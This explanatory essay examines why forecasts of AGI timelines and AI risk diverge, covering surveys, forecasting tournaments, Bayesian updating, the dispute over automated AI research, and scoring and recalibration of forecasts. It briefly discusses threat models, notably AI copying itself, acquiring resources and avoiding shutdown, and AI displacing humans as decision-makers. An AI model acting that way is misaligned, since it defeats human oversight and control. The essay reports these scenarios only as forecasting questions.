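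**Accelerationists** believe that faster technological progress is the best way to cure diseases and make people richer, and that delay also harms people. Many also worry about losing a race with rival countries. One of Field's respondents complained that the United States was copying Europe by restricting AI while "enemy nations" overtook it.

**Critics focused on present harms** think speculation about superintelligence distracts from what companies and governments are doing with AI now, such as surveillance, discrimination and the spread of false information. Another respondent to Field's survey said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", rather than evil AI.

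People who see AI as a normal technology compare it with electricity or the internet. They expect it to change the world a great deal, but over decades, because businesses and institutions take a long time to reorganise around a new invention. They think people can stay in control by using and improving existing kinds of rules.

Accelerationists and safety researchers disagree about most policies, but many people in both camps expect AGI soon, so neither camp is defined by its timelines. Because accelerationists hope AGI will come soon and safety researchers fear it will, the same wish can't explain both camps' timelines. What their friends and colleagues expect could still influence people in both camps, either because they want to fit in or because they hear the same arguments every day.

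### Whether group membership predicts timelines

Field's survey of 111 AI experts comes close to linking a camp with timelines. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these were the average scores:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
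| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers probably had shorter timelines than the others, since they were more confident that current methods could lead to AGI. However, the statement about AGI being too far away combines a date with a judgment about what is worth worrying about, so two people who both expect AGI in 2050 could answer it in opposite ways. The survey's only other question about timing was when AGI *should* be built. The survey also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

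Field also found that most of the experts knew little about the ideas behind AI safety. Only 21% were at least fairly familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running. Experts who were less familiar with it were more likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

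Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research, rather than from disagreeing with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, and people who know the jargon are likely to have spent time with others who use it. A small experiment in the survey could have helped to separate these explanations. Respondents read a short passage chosen at random, either an argument that advanced technology was dangerous or ordinary AI news. Neither passage changed their opinions much. That doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test of it.

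LEAP provides the best evidence against the idea that people's AI timelines depend on their jobs. When Murphy and colleagues compared the panel's professions, only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a significant difference, little more than chance would produce. The panel's 76 industry members did not stand out from its 68 economists, although AI company staff have a reputation for being enthusiastic about AI and economists for being sceptical. This suggests that working in the industry does not strongly influence people's forecasts.

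This result is weaker evidence about the influence of money than it seems, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The others may have had much less to gain from short timelines. The comparison also does not rule out an influence from the camps. The 119 policy specialists included staff from AI Now, which is known for criticising the power of AI companies, and from GovAI, which studies how to govern advanced AI. If one camp gave high forecasts and the other gave low ones, these could cancel out and make the policy group look like everyone else.

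A better test would be to ask panelists which camp they identify with, if any, and compare the camps' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked the panel directly about AGI, so it would only need to add one question. If the forecasts differed, researchers would still have to find out whether people changed their forecasts after joining a camp or joined because of the forecasts they already held.

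Sacher and colleagues found that Anthropic's staff were far more likely than US adults to expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. But Anthropic's staff also differ from the public in what they know, why they chose their jobs, and what they stand to gain. Comparing them with equally knowledgeable researchers who have no financial stake would better show whether financial interest contributes to the gap.

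### When a motive should count

Financial interest can affect what people say even if they feel no loyalty to a group. Company leaders can profit from predicting short timelines and some critics from expressing scepticism, though the direction of the incentive isn't always obvious. An executive who says that AGI is two years away may attract investment but also invites regulation.

The argument that listeners should discount people who profit from their predictions has several steps:

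1. The speaker gains if people believe that AGI is near.
2. People who gain from a claim are more likely to make it even if it is false.
3. The speaker's word is therefore weaker evidence than the word of someone with nothing to gain.
4. The speaker offers no evidence except their word.
5. Listeners should therefore give the claim little weight.

The first premise has to be checked for each speaker. The second is plausible and doesn't require anyone to lie, since Little and Nunnari found that just having to argue for a position changed what people believed. But sometimes the belief comes before the interest. A person who already expected AGI soon had a good reason to start an AI company, and would have given the same date without owning shares in it. One way to check which came first is to look for what they said before they had money at stake.

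In this example of the third step, a listener starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, then asks someone for a yes-or-no prediction. The percentages in the middle two columns are invented, and those in the last two are calculated using Bayes' rule.

| Who answers | Chance of "yes" if AGI will arrive by 2035 | Chance of "yes" if it won't | Listener's probability after "yes" | Listener's probability after "no" |
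|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forecaster with nothing to gain | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| An executive who gains from "yes" | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| An executive who always says "yes" | 100% | 100% | 50% | (never happens) |

The executive's "yes" is weaker evidence than the independent forecaster's, but it is still some evidence that AGI will arrive by 2035. If the executive would say "yes" in any case, the listener learns nothing and should stay at 50%. The executive's motive is no reason to go below 50% unless executives are more likely to say "yes" when AGI will not arrive by 2035 than when it will.

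A prediction that goes against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. If the executive in the table says "no", the listener's probability should fall to 20%, further than it would after a "no" from the independent forecaster. For the same reason, people should pay attention when a critic who has built a career on AI's failures says AGI may be close.

How much to discount a claim depends on how often the speaker would make it if it were false, and outsiders who know only the speaker's motive have to guess at this. Past predictions are a better guide because they reflect the speaker's interests, knowledge and judgment together. Company leaders' best-known predictions have mostly been for dates that were too early, which is a stronger reason to be cautious about their next ones than their owning shares.

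The fourth premise is often false. If an executive points to a published trend in test scores, anyone can check the scores and ask whether the trend is likely to continue. The executive's financial motive doesn't make the figures wrong or the reasoning invalid, because the argument would be just as good or bad if someone else made it.

A speaker's motive is still a reason to look for evidence they have left out. An executive may show investors only the tests on which a new model improved, and a critic may collect embarrassing mistakes that the latest models no longer make.

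Claims are much harder to check when only a company can see the evidence. For example, the public version of METR's assessment of Anthropic leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment and on Anthropic's account of its own work, so the speaker's interests matter again.

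## Why discussion and evidence rarely close the gap

Two honest, well-informed people with no motive to reach a particular answer can still give dates for AGI that are decades apart. They may have started with different assumptions. New evidence or months of argument can change both their estimates and still leave them far apart.

### Where a forecast starts

One way to forecast something new is to find similar things from the past, called a reference class, and see how they turned out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Suppose a forecaster lists 18 technologies of this kind and finds that none of them transformed the economy within ten years. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance that the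 next case will be different, gives

(0 + 1) / (18 + 2) = 5%

Other forecasters reason from mechanism, working out how the event would come about and judging each step. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, November 2026) extrapolates from how much AI is already speeding up AI research. If that acceleration compounds, her "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. A more cautious forecaster might see a 70% chance that AI will soon do AI research by itself and a 70% chance that AGI would then follow within ten years, which gives a 49% chance of both.

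People choose which reference class to use for AI, and that choice largely determines their answer. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some people who worry about AI compare it with the arrival of a more intelligent species, because large mammals died out on most continents after humans appeared. That comparison makes sudden change look normal.

Forecasts based on mechanisms also depend on choices. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that people disagree about whether the length of software tasks AI can do will double faster over time, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". Ten doublings would take AI from three-hour tasks to tasks of about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of work. If each doubling takes six months, all ten take five years. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the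 one before, they take three and a quarter years. If each later one takes 10% more, they take eight. All three curves can fit a few years of data reasonably well.

### Agreeing about the evidence and still disagreeing

Nadia and Jonas, two invented forecasters, have started from different places. Nadia gives AGI by 2035 a 5% chance and Jonas gives it 50%. A new result comes out, and they agree that it was three times likelier to happen if AGI will arrive by 2035 than if it won't. Bayes' rule tells them both to do the same thing:

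new odds = old odds × 3

Nadia's odds rise from 1:19 (5%) to 3:19 (about 14%), and Jonas's rise from 1:1 (50%) to 3:1 (75%). Both read the evidence the same way and triple their odds, but the gap between them grows from 45 percentage points to 61.

| Results of this strength so far | Nadia | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 14% | 75% |
| 2 | 32% | 90% |
| 3 | 59% | 96% |
| 4 | 81% | 99% |

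After two such results, their percentages are still further apart than when they began. It takes four results before both think AGI by 2035 is very likely, and those results must be independent, which is seldom true of results about AI. Jonas's odds stay 19 times Nadia's, and their percentages converge only because neither can go above 100%.

In practice people also disagree about what a result means. If Nadia thinks AI companies would have produced this result whether or not AGI was close, she should stay at 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor take roughly this view of news about what AI can do. Many readers warmed to their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, a reaction the two called "strange" in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect AI to change society slowly even if its abilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence about whether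 they are right. Their position is consistent, but it means that years of rapid progress on tests could have no bearing on their central claim, so they need other ways to find out if they are wrong.

### Paying people to persuade each other

Superforecasters and domain experts had a fair chance to change each other's minds in the XPT, because they worked in mixed teams and were rewarded for persuasion as well as accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that after a couple of months of discussion, superforecasters gave a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2100, and domain experts gave 3%. The organisers went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, and most of them didn't want to change their answers.

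Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the format was partly to blame. The persuasion stage covered 59 questions, and the organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few that mattered most, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he had spent so long talking to people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to argue the point.

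McCluskey's main success was with someone who found it deeply mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the problem began to look solvable. But answering one of several objections does little to change someone's mind, and McCluskey thought this person probably had several other doubts that the two of them never discussed.

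This account comes from one participant who saw only a small part of the tournament. He noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise, so the superforecasters he met may not have heard the best case for short timelines.

The disagreement was mostly about risk and only partly about dates. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.38% to 1%, still well below the experts' 3%. The groups did differ on some dates, such as when AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a human in conversation. Superforecasters expected this in 2060 and experts in 2045.

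Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. After considering whether to defer to so many careful people, he lowered his estimate to 20–25%. He went no lower because he thought some of the arguments McCluskey had encountered were poor. Other people's conclusions are evidence, but how much weight someone gives them depends on what they think of the reasons, and people who disagree with a conclusion usually think less of the reasons for it.

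### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute also tried a more intensive method, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The organisers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were domain experts suggested by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

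Sceptical and concerned participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement that remained.

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
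|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even some of this movement had nothing to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. By Bayes' rule, the sceptics' median moved as if they had seen evidence only 1.2 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, and the concerned group's moved as if they had seen evidence about 1.3 times as likely in the other direction. These updates are small, so neither side seems to have found the other's arguments very informative.

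The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this project were questions, mostly settled by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. For each one, they said how likely a "yes" was and what they would believe after a "yes" and after a "no". The institute gives an example of what a fairly good crux looks like. A concerned person at 25% thinks there's a 20% chance of "yes", and would drop to 6.2% after a "yes" and rise to 29.7% after a "no". The two possibilities average out to the original estimate:

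0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A person's possible updates, weighted by their likelihood, have to average out to zero, because anyone who expects to end up lower on average should already have lowered their estimate. Even with a good crux, a question whose answer could change their mind, the most likely outcome moves this person's estimate by less than five points.

One of the strongest cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. They had not been persuaded by theory, but such a finding would lead them to raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. If there were no such finding, the concerned group would worry less, since AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer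 was expected to shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Concerned and sceptical participants mostly had different cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Concerned participants wanted to know how research on aligning AI with human intentions would turn out, while sceptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and whether AI would be caught seeking power. Evidence that settled one group's doubts would therefore often mean little to the other. AI's near-term economic effects and many of its new abilities, which people argue about constantly, were weak cruxes for both groups.

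By contrast, it was highly informative for both groups whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is most likely because people would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising news, although some may just follow their peers.

As with the XPT, these figures are about danger, and people who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree on whether it will kill anyone. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned and 30% for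 the sceptics.

The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. That distrust has some basis. If an argument has six steps and each is 90% likely, the chance that all six hold is 53%. If each is 60% likely, the chance is 5%. People who differ modestly about each step can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion.

The project had only 22 participants, selected because they disagreed, so it can't show how discussion would affect people with views nearer the middle. Given its results, though, a few more hours of debate seem unlikely to have produced agreement among the participants.

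### Automated research or slow institutions

The best-known dispute about timelines today, between the AI Futures Project and *AI as Normal Technology*, is also about what happens after AI becomes very capable. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published their forecast that automated AI research would probably arrive in 2027. On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argued that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities.

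Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want to know how institutions could test drugs faster. They also expect AI to keep improving quickly rather than plateau.

Both forecasts could come true in 2027, because a laboratory might automate its own research while hospitals and courts went on much as before. The forecasts conflict over the few years after that. AI Futures Project calls its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to keep improving itself until it is so capable that calculations about what AI can't do no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles are mostly outside the AI system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

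Members of both groups wrote down what they agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in November 2025. They used "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that:

- Until strong AGI exists, AI will behave like a normal technology, because when it automates one task, some other task will hold up the work.
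- If companies build and deploy strong AGI within ten years, the results won't be normal at all.
- AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing tests, which doesn't mean it can do the experts' jobs.
- AI will be at least as important as the internet.
- Nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably act on human values, and a company that let AI improve itself rapidly in secret would be dangerous.

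The statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where some of its authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Everyone who signed it thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later the near future was in dispute too, with the AI Futures Project giving roughly even odds of comparable AI before 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor have said fairly clearly what would count against their view. They say strong AGI within ten years would mean that it had failed or was no longer useful. In their newsletter, they also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement by automating the research that produces better AI. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and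 both predictions can be tested much sooner. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything, because their claims depend on one another.

Slow progress is the main evidence against the AI Futures Project's view. After *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, had median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025 they had moved these to 2030, 2035 and 2033, partly because of events. The forecast for 2027 offers another test. Suppose the project's view implies a 70% chance of automated AI research by the end of that year, and a rival view implies 10%. A failure to automate it by then would be three times as likely under the rival view (90% against 30%), so someone who had thought the two views equally likely should then give the project's view a 25% chance. But a deliberate slowdown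 would make the test invalid, because the forecast assumes there won't be one.

The two sides are also trying to measure the step they disagree about. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents produced. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The test covered only one technique, and models are changing quickly, but continued low scores on this kind of test through 2027 would be harder for the AI Futures Project to explain than for its critics.

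Some of the dispute is about the present. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the two sides can't agree on how fast people are adopting AI, and that each side grows more certain as evidence comes in. One side notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The other notes that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. The first figure is about people trying a free product, while the second is about people changing how they use it.

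### One report, several readings

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and people changed their minds by different amounts in response. Lifland and colleagues called the estimate the biggest single reason for their new forecast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many people remained sceptical.

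Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but doesn't address the step people disagree on. People with long timelines usually doubt that automated research would lead quickly to AI that beats experts in every field, since AI might lack data from those other fields. Suppose Nadia and Jonas both read the report and raise their estimate that AI will soon automate AI research from 30% to 70%. If Nadia gives superintelligence a 10% chance of following quickly and Jonas gives it 80%, her estimate for superintelligence soon rises from 3% to 7% and his from 24% to 56%. The gap between them grows from 21 to 49 percentage points, even though they agree completely about the report.

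*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the same two claims. Davidson made a large revision towards AI fully automating AI research soon, and a moderate one towards this making AI's abilities improve ever faster. For that to happen, better AI must provide more research labour, the labour must produce more research even without extra computing power, and the research must produce better AI. He thinks the report is strong evidence for the first link but weaker evidence for the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't held research back yet but still could.

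Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with them. One reason is that Anthropic may have increased its computing power for experiments faster than usual, which would explain some of the speed-up without AI's help. Another is that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. A survey at OpenAI suggested a speed-up of only about 1.3 times by the same method, but this is too low for a comparison with no AI, because the researchers were comparing the latest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful.

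How much a reader's view changes also depends on how much they trust the report. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report, had withheld much of the evidence, and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A reader who suspects that METR would have reached a similar figure anyway should change their view less than one who doesn't.

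### Stubbornness or reasonable caution

LEAP has a larger sample of people responding to the same months of news. When it repeated its question about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where electricity ranks at 8, experts and the public had moved slightly further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures show a bigger change for superforecasters.

| Group | Mean in summer 2025 | Mean in spring 2026 | Change |
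|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Over nine months, superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Evidence can therefore bring groups together. But the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled over the same period, from 0.32 to 0.64. Most individuals hardly moved, with 74% staying within one point of their first answer. Of the rest, 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a point.

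A small revision doesn't by itself show that someone is stubborn. Nine months is a short time in a forecast for 2040, and a person who already expected rapid progress in 2025 had little reason to change their forecast when it came. Someone with a very low estimate should move only a few points even after strong evidence, as Nadia did when she went from 5% to 14%.

The direction of a forecaster's revisions over several years is more informative than the size of any one revision. A forecaster who can tell that the next piece of news will probably shorten their timeline should shorten it now, so a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that each was too small. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, but in 2026 it has moved them earlier three times. Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026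 Timelines Update* (2026), and the group's timelines then shortened slightly in August and sharply in November. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the group had been reacting too slowly. Tadepalli suspects that the people who rushed to revise in November overreacted, and calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric".

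Researchers can test for stubbornness more directly if people say beforehand what would change their minds. The participants in the adversarial collaboration did this, and most of their questions resolve in 2030. If METR reports by then that an AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, a sceptic who promised to go from 0.1% to 1% but stays at 0.1% would seem stubborn. A sceptic who does go to 1% will have updated as promised but will still be far below 20%.

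## Measuring and correcting overconfidence

Once some of a forecaster's questions have resolved, analysts can measure how overconfident the forecaster was and adjust the forecasts that are still open. They don't have to know why the forecaster erred, which helps in a dispute where each side accuses the other of bias. But they need many outcomes, and they have to assume that the forecaster will keep making the same kind of mistake.

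### Scoring a bad miss

The XPT's forecasts of an AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which the Forecasting Research Institute published, show how much the choice of scoring rule matters. By the Brier score, superforecasters and experts both did about as badly as possible. The other common rule, the logarithmic score, depends only on the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

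log penalty = −log₂(probability given to the outcome)

The unit is the bit. Giving the outcome a 50% chance costs one bit, 25% costs two bits and 12.5% costs three.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance given to an AI gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier penalty | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Log penalty | 5.4 bits | 3.5 bits |
| Brier penalty if AI had failed | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Log penalty if AI had failed | 0.03 bits | 0.13 bits |

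The log score separates the two groups more clearly because it has no upper limit. A Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so two forecasts that are both far too low get similar penalties. The log penalty grows by one bit every time the probability halves. The experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so their log penalty was 1.9 bits lower.

That ratio also shows how much the result should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader thinks 2.3% and 8.6% are equally likely to have been the right probability. The gold medal should raise the reader's confidence in 8.6% from 50% to 79%.

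*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that log penalties for independent events add up to the penalty for predicting all of them at once. Over the tournament's four AI tests, the penalties total 15 bits for superforecasters and 9 for experts, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the tests were independent. They weren't, so that figure overstates the evidence.

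*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) relates scores to the decisions that people base on forecasts. Suppose some schools would have changed how they teach mathematics if they had thought an AI gold was likely enough. The experts' forecast was 8.6% and the superforecasters' was 2.3%, so a school that needed a 5% chance would have acted only on the experts' forecast. A school that needed 1% would have acted on either forecast, and one that needed 20% on neither. The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold from 0% to 100%, and the two forecasts lead to different decisions only at the few thresholds between them. The log score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%.

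The log score is proper, as the Brier score is, so it rewards honesty. For someone who believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected log penalty is

−*q* log₂ *p* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome as an example of an improper rule. Someone who believes 70% and says so expects a gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Saying 100% reduces it to 0.30, so a tournament that used this rule would reward overconfidence.

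Scoring forecasters by how often they were on the right side of 50% is only weakly proper. It neither rewards nor discourages exaggeration, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score. Dimitriadis and colleagues call a rule strictly proper when reporting one's actual belief is the only way to get the best expected score, as it is with the Brier and log scores.

The log score's weakness is that a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can make up for. This happened in a comparison of solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues analyse. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better average Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 compared with 0.193), but its average log penalty was infinite. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the log score treats a mistaken zero as "an unforgivable sin".

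The choice between the Brier score and the log score for AI forecasts depends on whether the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters. For an event with a true chance of 0.1%, the Brier score treats forecasts of 0% and 0.2% as equally bad. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the two rules for rare events and suggests that the Brier score may be suitable when overconfidence is less dangerous. Someone planning for a small chance of very sudden AI progress has good reason to prefer the log score.

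Analysts can also score a whole timeline at once with the continuous ranked probability score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists among the strictly proper rules. The score adds up the Brier penalties for every possible deadline, so a forecaster who expected an AI milestone in 2027 receives a smaller penalty if it comes in 2028 than if it comes in 2035.

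### Drawing a calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, an analyst groups a forecaster's resolved forecasts by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each group, the analyst plots the share of events that happened against the average stated probability. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. An overprecise forecaster's curve is too flat. For example, 25% of the events given a 10% chance might happen, and only 75% of those given a 90% chance. If the whole curve lies below the diagonal, the forecaster's probabilities are too high at every level, which is a directional error.

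The choice of groups can change the curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a warning that this choice lets an analyst "fudge results", deliberately or not. They recommend an automatic method that sorts the forecasts by probability and merges neighbouring groups only where the curve would otherwise go down. Suppose 50% of the events forecast at 40% happened, but only 40% of an equal number forecast at 60% did. The method merges the two groups and plots an observed frequency of 45% for both.

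A reliable curve takes far more outcomes than most people expect. If a calibrated forecaster gives *n* independent events a probability *p*, the share that happens will typically differ from *p* by about

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20 events a 70% chance each, the standard error of the share that happen is about 10 percentage points, so that share could easily be anywhere from 50% to 90%. An analyst needs about 320 events to measure that one point on the calibration curve to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

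Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show the problem by simulating 100 studies of a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will get worse in hospital. Each study had 100 patients, and the model's probabilities were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the calibration curves still showed rates from about 60% to 100%. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 200 cases where the event happened and 200 where it didn't, while the XPT has 38 resolved questions. Riley and colleagues consider this rule only a starting point, since the number needed also depends on how the predictions are spread out.

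A good curve also doesn't show that a forecaster knows much. Analysts can split the average Brier score into three parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the penalty for stating percentages that don't match how often the events happen. Discrimination is the credit for telling likely cases from unlikely ones, and uncertainty measures how hard the questions were. In the solar comparison, flares occurred on about 30% of days, so uncertainty was about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster.

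| Flare forecasts | Average Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency NOAA | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

The Korean forecasts were almost as well calibrated as NOAA's but only half as good at telling the days apart. Trinity's forecasts were better than the Korean ones at telling the days apart but less well calibrated. Correcting the percentages in hindsight would improve Trinity's score to 0.159 and the Korean agency's only to 0.177, because the correction can't supply knowledge that a forecaster never had.

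### Correcting probabilities

The usual repair works on the odds. To recalibrate a forecast, an analyst multiplies its log-odds by a factor *b*, which is the same as raising the odds to the power *b*:

new odds = (old odds)^*b*

A factor *b* below 1 moves every forecast towards 50%, and a factor above 1 moves it further away. With *b* = 0.6, a forecast of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, becomes odds of 19^0.6 ≈ 5.9 to 1, or about 85%.

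| Stated probability | After correction with *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.4% |
| 95% | 85% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 2.3% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

The correction applies equally to both sides of the timelines dispute. It lowers an enthusiast's 99.9% forecast of AGI by 2040 by about 1.5 percentage points and raises a sceptic's 0.1% forecast by the same amount. These changes are large in terms of odds, with the sceptic's forecast going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 63.

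Analysts have to choose *b* from past forecasts, and a factor that fits the past may not fit the future. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) tested this on economists whom the European Central Bank surveyed between 2001 and 2017. For almost every forecast, a factor chosen in hindsight improved accuracy, but these factors varied widely. For the same inflation figure, one economist's forecast needed a factor of 0.62 and another's 3.91.

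The fairer test was to take the best factor from earlier forecasts that had already resolved and apply it to new ones. These are the average penalties, on a version of the Brier score for forecasts spread over several ranges:

| Forecast | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.090 | 0.061 |
| Growth, current year | 0.186 | 0.127 |
| Inflation, year after next | 0.275 | 0.365 |
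| Growth, year after next | 0.320 | 0.472 |

Recalibration improved 79% of the individual forecasts for the current year, across inflation, growth and unemployment. For the year after next, it made the average forecast clearly worse. An analyst has to wait longer to learn the recalibration factor for a long-range forecast, and the economy may have changed by then. Recalibration also improved influenza predictions from a wide variety of forecasters in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2022), but flu returns every year, so there are regular outcomes to learn from.

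A correction factor learned from economists' earlier two-year forecasts can make their new two-year forecasts worse. There is therefore little reason to trust a factor learned from one-year forecasts of test scores to correct a 20-year forecast of AGI, though it may still help correct forecasts of next year's test scores.

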